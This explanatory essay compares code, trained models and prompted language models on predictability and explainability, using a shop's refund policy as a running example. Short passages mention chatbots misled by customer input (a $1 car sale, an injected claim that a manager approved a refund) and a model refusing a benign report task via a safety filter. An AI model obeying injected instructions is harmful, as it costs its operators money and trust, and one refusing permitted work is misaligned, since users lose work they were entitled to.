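# Code, trained models and prompts: how predictable and how explainable is each?

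## What are the three ways of instructing a computer, and what do "predictable" and "explainable" mean?

People instruct computers in three main ways. They write code, which sets out the steps of a calculation in a programming language. They train a model on examples of one task, using an automatic procedure to find a calculation that reproduces the examples. Or they take a general-purpose generative model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and tell it in ordinary language what to do. These methods differ in how well people can predict what the computer will do, and in what kind of reason they can give afterwards for what it did. Both matter when a computer's output determines a decision about a person, such as whether a bank approves a loan or a shop gives a refund.

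Suppose a shop wants a computer to approve or refuse refund requests. Each request comes with an order record and a message from the customer. With *explicit code*, a programmer writes a rule that approves a request if it arrives within the return period and the item is unused, and otherwise refuses it. With a *task-specific model*, the shop collects past requests and the decisions its staff made, and trains a model to give the same decisions. With a *prompted model*, the manager writes a paragraph asking a general-purpose model to approve reasonable requests and stop abuse, and sends it to the model with the returns policy and each request.

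### Karpathy's three kinds of software

The best-known version of this division comes from Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI and directed AI at Tesla. His 2017 essay "Software 2.0" starts from the space of all possible programs. A programmer who writes code picks out one point in that space, line by line. Someone who trains a neural network picks no point. They state a goal, for instance agreement with the staff's past decisions, and choose the general form of the network, which marks off a region of the space. An optimisation procedure then searches the region for a program that meets the goal well. Karpathy called ordinary code Software 1.0 and the networks that come out of the search Software 2.0. (He has since recast the contrast as one between what people can specify and what they can verify.)

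So the programmer at the shop can say why each line of the refund rule is there. The person who trained the network can describe the goal and the examples, but nobody wrote the program that the search produced.

Karpathy (2025) added a third kind in his keynote *Software Is Changing (Again)*. He described large language models, which are generative models trained on very large amounts of text, as a new sort of computer that people program in English, and he thought the change big enough to call it Software 3.0. duncan.dev's *Karpathy on Software 3.0 and LLMs as “people spirits”* summarises his point that a Software 2.0 network has a fixed function. It sorts things into categories, and anyone who wants different categories has to retrain it. The manager can change how a prompted model treats gifts by adding a sentence to the prompt.

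Karpathy partly believes that each kind of software replaces the one before, as the version numbers imply. In *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, Wang (2025) reports his view that Software 3.0 is "eating" the other two and that people will rewrite a huge amount of software. But the diagram in the talk shows a patchwork of all three, and the shop would probably combine them too. Code would look up the order and pay out the money, a task-specific model would estimate the chance of fraud, and a prompted model would read the customer's message and draft the reply.

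Software 2.0 means neural networks, but statisticians were fitting much simpler models to examples long before that term existed, and some of those models are small enough to read. A program counts as explicit code no matter who or what wrote it. If a language model writes the refund program and the shop then runs that program, the language model plays no part in any later decision.

### Weights, tests and prompts

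One of the simplest task-specific models is a logistic regression. It takes a few facts about a request (days since purchase, price, the customer's earlier refunds) and multiplies each by a number called a *weight*, or parameter. It then adds up the products and turns the total into a probability that the staff would have approved the request. *Training* sets the weights by comparing the model's outputs with the staff's decisions, changing the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times.

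A manager can check the decision of a model with three weights by hand. A deep network passes the same facts through many layers of weighted sums, often with millions of weights, and hardly any single weight corresponds to something the manager could name. Both are task-specific models that the shop instructs by supplying examples, but the three-weight model is much easier to explain.

A model's agreement with its training examples proves little, because a large enough model can memorise them. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure performance on those, which is called a *held-out test*. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) collects definitions of the terms that an international panel of experts raised when asked about trust in AI. It classes the held-out test as an internal evaluation,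 distinct from external validation, which uses data from outside the developer's own collection. Both are needed because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. If the shop trained its model on returned clothes and now starts selling phones, a good score on held-out clothes is weak evidence of how well the model will work on phones.

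A prompted model also has weights, usually billions of them, but its developer has already set them and the shop doesn't change them. Instead, the shop supplies text. The model processes text in *tokens*, which may be whole words or parts of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. Its *context window* is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account at once. This text includes the instructions, the returns policy, the customer's message and the answer so far. The *system prompt* is the standing part of this text, which the service's operator puts in place before the customer writes anything.

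Karpathy has compared a language model to a colleague with amnesia, whose only working memory is the context window. In the remarks that Wang collects, he also distinguishes two ways of changing a model's behaviour. Further training alters the parameters and instils something like habits, while a change to the system prompt is more like a note to oneself. This is useful for the shop, because anyone can read the system prompt and an edit takes effect with the next request. But the prompt is only part of the program. The behaviour also depends on the weights, which are not in English.

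### Four properties that come apart

Writers on AI often use "random", "unreliable", "unpredictable" and "opaque" as if they meant the same thing. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) does better than most. It separates unpredictability, which makes a system hard to verify, from lack of explainability, which makes a system hard to trust and its failures hard to diagnose. But it also contrasts unpredictable networks with "deterministic software", and determinism is not the difference. A network with fixed weights, computed exactly and without any random draw, is as deterministic as a payroll program, so something else must make it hard to predict.

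*Determinism* means that the same input under the same conditions always gives the same output. *Reliability* is how regularly a system does what it should; Doyle and colleagues tie it to the system's record on the same task. *Predictability* is how well someone with stated information and resources can say beforehand what a system will do, or whether it will succeed. *Explainability* is how far someone can say, in terms a person can understand, why the system produced a given output. Usage varies, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "reliability" as an umbrella term that includes repeatable behaviour and predictable failure. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing systems, because each of the four properties can be present without any one of the others.

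A deterministic system can be predictable to one observer and unpredictable to another. A pseudo-random number generator applies fixed arithmetic to a starting number, called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence. Someone who knows the formula and the seed can predict every number, but someone who sees only the output of a good generator can do no better than guess. The generator is the same in both cases, so predictability must depend on who is predicting as well as on the system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines its formal measure of unpredictability relative to a set of predictors with a limited budget. In principle, some computable predictor can predict a deterministic system exactly, but finding that predictor is in general intractable.

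*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) borrows two terms from uncertainty theory. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing something that one could know, such as the seed, and more observation reduces it. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, so more observation doesn't reduce it. For example, a person can know everything about how a die works and still be unable to predict the next throw.

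Even when a model's output is random, however, some features of it may still be predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech. The company may well want to be surprised by the wording, but it would like to know in advance whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offence and persuade people to buy. Similarly, nobody at the shop needs to foresee the exact words of the reply to a customer, so long as they can foresee whether the decision in it will be right.

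A system can be predictable without being reliable. If it always fails, it is useless, but anyone can predict its next result. A more instructive example from the same work has six imaginary self-driving systems that are equally reliable on average, each with an expected performance of 62.5%. One system's results depend on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is. For two of the six, no simple pattern in bends or fog explains the failures. A passenger can make good use of the car that has trouble only with bends, by taking it on straight roads.

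Drawing on safety-critical engineering, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that known and expected failures are often preferable to rare and unpredictable ones. This depends on how bad a failure could be. A shop whose worst outcome is a wrongly paid refund might reasonably prefer the rare, unpredictable failure, but an airline would not.

A deterministic program is not necessarily reliable. A refund program that confuses the day with the month will refuse the same valid request every time. A program can also be reliable without being deterministic. Some standard sorting algorithms make random choices but always return a correctly sorted list. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the aviation standard DO-178C requires both deterministic behaviour and extensive testing. Requiring both makes sense because a deterministic program that passes a test once will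 pass it again under the same conditions, but somebody still has to run the test.

Explainability is independent of determinism. If the shop draws lots to choose which requests its staff will check by hand, it can fully explain why any request was chosen, because that request's lot was drawn, even though a second draw could pick different requests. A deep network, however, can give the same answer every time through a calculation that no one can follow.

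Schuff and colleagues used a program in their experiments that is explainable but unreliable. It judges whether a restaurant review is positive by looking up a score for each word and adding the scores; a total above zero counts as positive. Anyone can follow this method, but it rates "Wasn't good..." as positive because it cannot handle negation properly. A network that classified nearly every review correctly, but in a way nobody could describe, would be the opposite case.

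Predictability and explainability are the pair that people most easily confuse. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel. An engineer may be able to explain the failure correctly afterwards, even if nobody could have predicted it. Conversely, the passenger who avoids winding roads can predict that bends will cause trouble without knowing why.

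Schuff and colleagues tested whether explanations helped 200 participants predict the word-scoring program. Each participant saw 20 example reviews with the program's verdicts, half of them wrong, then guessed its verdict on new sentences and rated how predictable it seemed. Some groups also saw a heatmap or bar chart of how much each word had counted, and some could try out their own sentences. Explanations changed how predictable the program seemed but not how often people predicted it correctly. In two further groups, the researchers added random noise to the word scores. People in those groups predicted less accurately but did not find the program any less predictable.

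Each group had 25 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from explanations. The charts also showed how much each word contributed but not whether it pushed towards a positive or a negative verdict, which made it hard to add the contributions up. A better explanation might have helped more. People who felt the system was predictable were somewhat more likely to predict it correctly, while those who trusted it more were less likely to. Still, asking people whether they understand a system is a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict it.

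### Three requests for an explanation

When a shop refuses a customer a refund and she asks why, her question could mean at least three things, and an answer to one may not help with the others.

The customer might be asking which steps ran. A record would answer her by showing that the program fetched the order, counted the days since purchase, compared the count with the limit, and refused. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) calls the ability to keep such a record *traceability*, and defines it separately from explainability, which requires that people can understand the result. This is a good distinction because a developer could in principle log every multiplication in a deep network, and the log would be complete and accurate but would not help the customer.

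Or she might be asking which features of her request mattered. The answer would then name those features, and perhaps a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, the request might have been refused because of its date, and would have gone through a week earlier. Such an answer can be short even when the trace is enormous, but it can also be wrong if the method that produced it misdescribes the calculation. *Faithfulness* is the usual term for how accurately an explanation reports what produced the output. Schuff and colleagues chose their simple program partly because its word scores are the calculation, so a chart of them is faithful. With a large language model, they would have needed a separate explanation method, which might not have been faithful.

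Finally, she might accept all of this and ask why the rule is a good one. Why should a present bought in November count as late in January? The answer depends on the shop's costs, consumer law, and what the manager thinks is fair. A record of the program's steps won't include those reasons, although a careful programmer may have explained them in a comment. The question is harder to answer for a trained model. The shop can defend its choice of examples and its goal of matching the staff's decisions, but no one considered the resulting rule and adopted it.

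Discussions of explainable AI tend to treat these different requests as one. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes the field's aim as both finding out what exactly led to a decision and giving justifications when things go wrong. Prompted models make the two easier to confuse, because such a model will write a sensible defence of the refusal whenever someone asks for one. The defence may be a good argument for the returns policy and still not describe how the model arrived at the refusal. The same paper warns that language models can imitate human explanations without supplying the actual ones.

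## How does an instruction become behaviour in each of the three?

Suppose the shop's returns policy is one sentence: a customer gets a refund if she bought the item at most 30 days ago and has not opened it. Suppose also that a customer wants to return an unopened item she bought 31 days ago, and her message explains that she was in hospital. A strict reader of the policy would refuse her, while a sympathetic member of staff might not. Whether the computer refunds her depends on how it turns the policy into a decision.

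### Code: the language fixes what each statement does

As explicit code, the policy might look like this:

```
if days <= 30 and unopened:
    decision = "approve"
else:
    decision = "refuse"
```

A programming language has rules, called its *semantics*, that fix what each kind of statement does. The symbol `<=` compares two numbers and gives true or false. The word `and` gives true only when both sides are true. An `if` statement runs its first branch when the condition is true, and the `else` branch otherwise. These rules determine what the whole program does, whatever the programmer intended, and anyone who knows the language can work out the result by hand. For this customer, `days` is 31, so the comparison is false, the whole condition is false, and the program refuses.

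The hospital stay makes no difference, because the program has no variable for it. The semantics also don't prevent programming mistakes. If the programmer had typed `<` instead of `<=`, the program would also refuse customers on day 30, so someone still has to check that the program matches the policy.

For this reason, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, distinguish two specifications that a developer needs: a *statement specification*, which describes what a task should achieve, and a *solution specification*, which lets someone verify the result. The shop's policy sentence is a statement specification. The solution specification could be a list of test requests with the right decision for each, including a request made on exactly day 30.

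### Training: the instruction is the data plus the objective

For a task-specific model, the instruction consists of the staff's past decisions and a goal, which a formula can state exactly. Let xᵢ be the facts about past request i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the staff approved it and 0 if they refused. Let f(xᵢ; θ) be the probability of approval that the model computes from those facts with weights θ. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over all n examples:

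θ* = argmin over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The loss L is a penalty for a poor prediction. In logistic regression it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what the staff did, so the penalty is much larger for a confident mistake than for an uncertain one.

Suppose that training on the shop's records produces this score:

score = 1.5 − 0.1·days + 2·sealed + 0.9·hardship

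Here *sealed* and *hardship* are 1 if they apply and 0 if they don't. Someone had to decide to record hardship, and that decision is part of the instruction too. The customer's request scores 1.5 − 3.1 + 2 + 0.9 = 1.3. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this into a probability of 0.79. If the shop approves every request above 0.5, she gets her refund.

The weights also show how the staff had been treating other customers. Without the hospital stay, her request would have scored 0.4, a probability of 0.60, and the model would still have approved it. It approves sealed items until about day 35, or about day 44 with hardship. It also approves opened items until about day 15, although the policy never allows them. The model learned the staff's practice rather than the policy because only their decisions entered the calculation.

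A single step of training shows how a staff decision changes the weights. Suppose this request is one of the training examples and the current weights give it 0.79. If the staff approved it, the prediction was 0.21 too low, so the procedure raises the hardship weight by 0.21 times a small step size. If they refused it, the prediction was 0.79 too high, so the procedure lowers the weight by 0.79 times the step size. After many passes through the records, the weights settle where these adjustments balance. In a deep network, a method called backpropagation calculates the corresponding adjustment for every weight.

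Karpathy's *Software 2.0* describes a trained network's source code as its dataset and general form, which training "compiles" into the finished program. When the network fails on rare cases, its developers add labelled examples of those cases instead of editing a line of code.

But a compiler has to preserve the meaning of every line, whereas training only has to make the average loss small. If 5 of the shop's 10,000 past requests mention a hospital, a model could get all five wrong and hardly raise the average. Changing the instruction is also harder for a trained model. To shorten the return period to 14 days, a programmer changes one number. The model's owner needs example decisions that follow the new rule, and when the rule changes, none exist unless somebody relabels the old ones.

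### Prompting: the instruction and the input arrive as one text

Once the prompted model has the shop's text and the customer's request, its weights determine a probability for every possible reply:

p(output | prompt, input; weights)

The vertical bar means "given". Since the model produces one token at a time, this probability is a product with one factor for each token in the reply:

p(output | prompt, input; weights) = Πₜ p(tokenₜ | prompt, input, earlier tokens; weights)

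At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often partly at random, and adds it to the text used for the next step. This procedure does not guarantee that the model compares 31 with 30. If the model replies that the request is a day late, it does so because training made such a reply probable after such a text.

Stoica and colleagues illustrate the contrast between prompts and code with two ways to sort a list of numbers, both of which work. In the first, a developer writes a Python program from a document describing the task, and somebody runs the program on the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9. In the second, a user sends ChatGPT one sentence asking it to sort the numbers, followed by the same list.

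The sorting program exists before the list arrives. People can read it and test it on other lists, and no list can change its procedure. The prompt, however, contains both the task and the input, and there is no separate sorting procedure to extract and inspect. Only the model's weights determine which part of the text acts as the task and which part as the input.

This is a bigger problem when the input comes from a customer. If she writes that the manager has already agreed to her refund, that sentence goes into the same text as the policy. Stoica and colleagues' collection of failures includes a Chevrolet chatbot that agreed to sell a customer a late-model car for $1 and an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about whether a ticket qualified for a refund. The airline eventually had to honour what the chatbot had told him.

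### What shapes a prompted model's reply

A prompted model's weights come from two rounds of training. In the first, *pretraining*, the developer minimises the same kind of average loss as before, but on a huge collection of text, where the right answer at each point is the token that came next.

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) is an early statement of the view that prompting is "programming in natural language". The model they studied, GPT-3, approximates how people write. Its probabilities cover all the ways any person might continue a text, so an ambiguous prompt can produce replies that contradict one another. They therefore advised writing prompts that fit the wanted continuation and clash with the unwanted ones.

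Reynolds and McDonell also questioned whether the examples in prompts teach the model anything. In a French-to-English translation test, a version of GPT-3 scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, when the prompt contained only the names of the two languages, some colons and the French phrase. It scored 27.9 with ten solved examples in the format GPT-3's developers had used. Adding one example to the bare prompt lowered its score to 27.6. They concluded that a prompt mostly locates a task that the model has already learned.

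One translation task is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, and on a smaller version of GPT-3 the ten examples did slightly better than the bare prompt. But the formula does support part of that conclusion. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the shop can only choose among behaviours that the weights already make possible.

The second round is *post-training*, which adjusts the weights so that the model carries out requests instead of just continuing them. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) describes an early success, InstructGPT. Its developers trained it on human-written demonstrations and then on human ratings of its answers. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

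Post-training can also change which part of an instruction takes priority. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model with 8 billion parameters whenever a program confirmed that its answer met a stated constraint. Its score on new constraints rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. However, when asked for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice, many models would prioritise the recipe, while models with this extra training tend to prioritise the constraint. In an extreme case, one of them answered a maths question about a flower shop with little more than the required keywords, repeated many times.

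So two models given the same returns policy could differ in whether they prioritize the letter of a rule or the purpose of the request. The manager couldn't tell from the prompt which kind of model she had.

The position of an instruction also matters. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models the same sets of rules, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and varied the format between markdown, plain text, prose and tables. With 160 rules, position mattered at least as much as format for four of the five models, but the better position differed between models. Someone who switches models may therefore have to rearrange their prompt.

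The prompted model may refuse the customer who was in hospital, because 31 is over the limit of 30. It may approve her request, because much human writing makes allowances for illness. Or it may escalate the request to a member of staff. A sensible person could write any of these replies after reading the policy and her message. To find out which is most likely, the manager has to try the model on requests like hers.

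### How reliably do current models follow instructions?

Researchers usually measure instruction-following with *checkable constraints*, requirements that a short program can verify, such as a word limit or a phrase that must appear. The best-known such test, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint. By 2025, even some very small models scored above 80% on it.

Pyatkin and colleagues thought models had become too closely fitted to those 25 types. They built a new test, IFBench, with 58 other types attached to 300 requests from real users. One constraint, for example, requires two statements for every question in the response. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%, so skill with familiar kinds of instruction had not carried over to unfamiliar ones.

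Newer models still have trouble with these constraints in longer conversations. For *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 1,245 conversations in which a user takes four to ten turns and states one to three IFBench constraints along the way. The model's final answer must meet all of them. To rule out impossible tasks, they kept a conversation only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had met every constraint in at least one of eight tries. The average success rate across 14 models was 25.1%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 48.4%. Reasoning before answering raised the success rate of one open model, Qwen3.5 27B, from 22.3% to 37.6%, but made its responses many times longer.

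Models follow ordinary instructions better than instructions about exact word positions, which few shops need. Xu and colleagues also wrote 1,471 tasks with requirements such as keeping to a persona or staying within a topic. Three language models judged the answers and found that the tested models met 90.6% of the individual requirements. But a typical task had six or seven requirements, and the share of tasks with every requirement met ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%.

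Claude Opus 4.6 came first on these tasks, but it had also written them, solved the ones that stayed in the set, and served as one of the judges, so its lead is somewhat suspect. The absolute scores are also uncertain, because a model's result varied by about 7 points depending on the judge. Judges can also pass far too many answers. Kutomanov cites an experiment with ten instructions at once in which a judge model passed 65.7% of the answers and a program passed 21.3%.

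#### Why success falls as instructions accumulate

A model can usually follow each instruction and still often fail to follow all of them together. If it meets each of k independent requirements with probability q, it meets them all with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.95 and k = 20, that is about 0.36.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested whether failures really are independent. She gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints at a time, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs, and a program checked every answer. Failing one constraint turned out to be only weakly related to failing another. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time on average, but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. (A single q of 0.41 would give less than 0.1%. The true figure is probably higher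 because the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones.)

GPT-5.5's chance of meeting every constraint fell below half at seven constraints, and Claude Opus 4.7's at six. For 12 of the 15 models, it fell below half at three or fewer. Planning before writing did not help, and correcting the answer afterwards or taking the best of five attempts delayed the fall by only one or two constraints. Some of the low scores may be due to the program checking more than the answer. More than half the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro left out the markers that were supposed to surround its answer, so the program checked its entire output, which could include its working.

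Other tests use far more instructions but make each one simpler. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report containing a list of required words, and increased the list from 10 words to 500. The two strongest models stayed nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, while weaker ones declined after a few dozen. At 500 words, the best model included 68% of them.

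Within a year, newer models had passed that limit. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in a 2026 blog post, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the older models got results similar to those in the original test, but several newer ones included all 500 words. When the test used a larger vocabulary, GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words at up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750.

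Some of the newer models also failed in new ways. Claude often returned an error instead of a report, apparently because certain combinations of words triggered a safety filter. When given more than 5,000 words to include, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report.

These results seem to conflict with those of Eliav, who tested up to 160 rules. With 80 or more, none of his five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, produced a perfect answer. But the two tests used different models and different measures. Arize counted the share of required words that appeared in the report, so a report could score 99% on 5,000 words and still lack 50 of them.

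That cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that met each of 80 independent rules 99% of the time would still meet all of them in about 45% of its answers. The kind of rule probably matters more. Including one required word rarely makes it harder to include another, but Eliav combined word limits, forbidden words, fixed openings and paragraph counts. If a model nearly always breaks even one of the rules, nearly every answer will fail.

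Companies' system prompts are closer to Eliav's mixture than to a list of words. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions from applications in which a model acts as an agent, for example by calling software tools. Even the best model followed fewer than 30% of them completely, according to Kutomanov, and the figure was close to zero for every model on instructions longer than 6,000 words. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

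The shop's policy has only two conditions, and a current model is likely to apply it correctly to most ordinary requests. The risk of mistakes grows as the manager adds rules about sale items, gifts, tone, languages and when to call a colleague. Even if the model scored well on checkable constraints, she would learn little about how it would handle the customer who was in hospital, because no short program can check whether that customer should get a refund.

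## Which frameworks compare the three?

The shop's manager has to choose between a rule, a trained model and a prompt before she can see how each one treats the customer who was in hospital. Several general frameworks might help her choose, but they compare quite different things, and most leave out at least one of the three.

### Nine ratings

One practitioner, advising technical leaders on choosing among the three, used Karpathy's version numbers and rated each kind of software on determinism, certainty and explainability. "Certainty" here means knowing what the system will do, which is close to predictability.

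| | Determinism | Certainty | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (Software 1.0) | High | High | High |
| Neural networks (Software 2.0) | Some | Probabilistic | Low |
| Prompts (Software 3.0) | Low | Low | High, in natural language |

The practitioner also added a "Software 1.5" for older machine learning methods, such as decision trees and linear regression, which are easier to read than a deep network. On this view, code suits taxes and aviation, networks suit problems where performance matters more than understanding, and prompts suit cases where people want to see the reasoning.

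The ratings come without measurements, so they are claims to be tested. Sending the same request a hundred times could test determinism, and asking people to forecast the decisions on new requests could test certainty.

Some of the ratings look doubtful even before they are tested. A network with fixed weights can be fully deterministic, so it is unclear what "some" refers to, though it might be training, which can produce different weights each time. The meaning of "explainability" also changes between rows, from someone being able to trace every decision in code to the model being able to generate a written explanation when prompted. If it meant traceability throughout, prompts would rate low.

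Software 1.5 is a useful addition because it separates the three-weight refund model from a deep network that does the same job. But the practitioner also includes support vector machines in it, and many of those are hard to interpret even though the method is old.

### Specifying a task and checking it

In *Verifiability*, a blog post from November 2025, Karpathy asked which tasks each kind of software is good at automating. He argues that in the 1980s, the best guide to whether a computer could take over a job was whether someone could write it down as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. With trained networks, the best guide is whether a machine can check the result. The network must be able to restart the task, attempt it many times and get an automatic score each time. He thinks this is why language models have improved quickly in maths and code, but more slowly in creative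 and strategic work and in tasks that need common sense.

The 30-day limit is easy to specify. Agreement with the staff's past decisions is hard to specify but easy to check, because the shop can score any attempt against its records. Whether to refund someone who was in hospital on day 30 is neither easy to specify nor easy to check, unless the manager decides it herself.

Karpathy's contrast is therefore a forecast about types of task. The manager can't use it to predict what will happen to a particular request, and it doesn't cover explanation. His summary has one line for code and one for trained networks but none for prompts. A manager who asks a model to "approve reasonable requests" gets a decision without having specified a procedure or supplied a check. If Karpathy is right, she should trust the model's judgement of what is reasonable less than its arithmetic, since its developer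 could check the arithmetic during training.

### Ten contrasts between code and prompts

*Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts directly with code and lists ten contrasts. Three concern the language used to write the instructions. The other seven concern the *runtime environment*, which is whatever carries out the instructions. For a prompt, this is the language model.

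| | Code | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Language** | | |
| Structure | Strict syntax with fixed meanings | Free-form text |
| Explicitness | Explicit operations | Ambiguous; depends on context |
| Correctness | A formal specification defines it; a syntax error is fatal | No general standard; a typo may slightly change the meaning |
| **Runtime** | | |
| Determinism | Same input, usually same output | Same prompt, possibly different output |
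| Human-like traits | None | Sensitivity to context and tone; bias |
| Limits of capability | Well defined | Unclear and changing |
| Errors | A message and a record of where the program failed | A reply that may be wrong, with no warning |
| Control | Engineers can pause the program and inspect each step | Engineers can only reword the prompt and try again |
| Access | Enforced permissions | Weak barriers against malicious instructions |
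| Memory | The program allocates and frees it | Nothing persists unless another system stores it |

The difference in errors is especially important for the shop. If an order record has no purchase date, the refund program will normally stop with an error message, and someone will look into it. The prompted model will probably reply to the customer anyway, and it might ask her for the date or assume one.

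However, Chen and colleagues conflate ambiguity with randomness when they attribute the inconsistency of prompts partly to the "probabilistic nature" of natural language. The returns policy would still be unclear about hospital stays if the model gave the same answer every time, and a model that picks its tokens at random can vary its answer even to a clear question. Rewriting the policy would reduce the ambiguity but might not reduce the randomness.

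The list also leaves out task-specific models, which makes it hard to tell where the contrasts come from. A deep network trained on returned clothes will give a probability for a phone without any warning. Its limits are unclear, and an engineer who pauses it halfway will find only numbers that are hard to interpret. This network has no prompt, so these three contrasts must come from training. Ambiguous instructions and customers who slip their own instructions into a message are problems of prompting.

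Some of the remaining contrasts apply only to a language model used on its own. The shop can add code that limits how much money the model can pay out and stores earlier conversations. People also often fail to record why they changed a prompt, so the manager may be able to read every sentence of her system prompt and still not know why one of them is there. Chen and colleagues cite research on real projects in which developers had documented only 21.9% of prompt changes.

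### Sorting the methods of explanation

*Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, covers trained and prompted language models but not code. It sorts explanation methods by whether people prompt the model or *fine-tune* it, which means training a pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task.

The survey also distinguishes *local* explanations of one output, such as why the model refused a particular customer, from *global* explanations of the whole model, such as how it generally treats late requests.

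For fine-tuned models, many of the local methods score each part of the input. The simplest removes one word at a time and measures how much the output changes. For prompted models, Zhao and colleagues describe broader aims, such as finding out how a model applies what it learned in pretraining to a new prompt, or how it learned to hold a conversation. They expected scoring the input to take a lot of computation when a model has billions of weights, but they also expected large models to help by writing out their reasoning. Written reasoning helps explain a model only if it is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

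The survey classifies uses of models, and the same model can be used in both ways. The shop could fine-tune a language model on past decisions and then put the returns policy in the model's prompt. An explanation of the refusal might then need to cover the past decisions, the prompt and how they interact. The survey also doesn't help with the three-weight refund model, which isn't a language model, or with predicting what any model will do.

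### What would someone have to understand?

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency, whereas the frameworks so far treat explainability as a matter of degree. *Functional transparency* is knowing the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the data and the hardware. She argues that a system can have any one of these without the others.

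Her examples show that ordinary code can lack each of them. Programmers who combine many smaller models into a climate model often add local fixes with no theoretical justification, until it is hard to say what algorithm the whole program follows. In cosmology, scientists ran the same model in two standard software packages and found previously unknown coding errors, although the intended calculation was clear. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data of a telescope carried by a balloon, so that correct code gives a wrong result.

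The shop's two-condition program is far simpler, and a programmer can easily know both its rule and its code. A wrong purchase date in the order record would still produce a wrong refusal, and the programmer could discover the error only by knowing what happened in that run.

An engineer who traces every weighted sum in a deep network still can't state the rule those sums implement, so Creel concludes that such networks lack functional transparency. The three-weight model has functional transparency because its formula is the rule.

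A prompted model's algorithm is in its weights, so a plain-English prompt doesn't give it functional transparency, though it can easily seem to. For run transparency, the shop would need the full text the model received, the exact model version and any random choices made during the reply. It can log some of this, but if it rents the model from a company that keeps the weights secret, it can't inspect the rest. Creel sets aside opacity that comes from secrecy, so her framework doesn't cover a problem that many users of prompted models have.

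#### Lipton's three tests for a trained model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divides the transparency of trained models differently. He objected that researchers kept calling these models "interpretable" without saying what they meant. A model is *simulatable* if a person could work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for example that it will settle on a single solution.

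The three-weight refund model does well on simulatability because anyone can do the sum, on decomposability because "days" and "sealed" mean something, and on algorithmic transparency because the mathematics of training such a model is well understood. A deep network does badly on all three, and so does a prompted model, however short its prompt. The refund program is simulatable and decomposable, but algorithmic transparency doesn't apply to it because nobody trained it.

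Lipton thought that no kind of model is readable by nature. A very long list of rules, a deep decision tree or a linear model with a huge number of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. For example, a shop with 4,000 refund rules might find a small network easier to understand. This is a good reason to distrust any table that rates all code "high" for explainability.

Creel objects that following one calculation isn't the same as understanding a system. If a request has no order number, the refund program may reject it on the first line. Anyone can follow that path without learning anything about the rest of the program. She allows that Lipton may have meant that a person should be able to follow every possible path, but she argues that even this would require a map of how the parts work together.

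Later writers have also changed what Lipton's terms mean. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), algorithmic transparency means that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. A deep network with published weights could meet that definition but not Lipton's. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as decomposable and algorithmically transparent too. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions, because a network with a handful of weights may be small enough to calculate by hand even though its training could have produced several different sets of weights. Whether a model counts as "transparent" therefore depends on the definition used.

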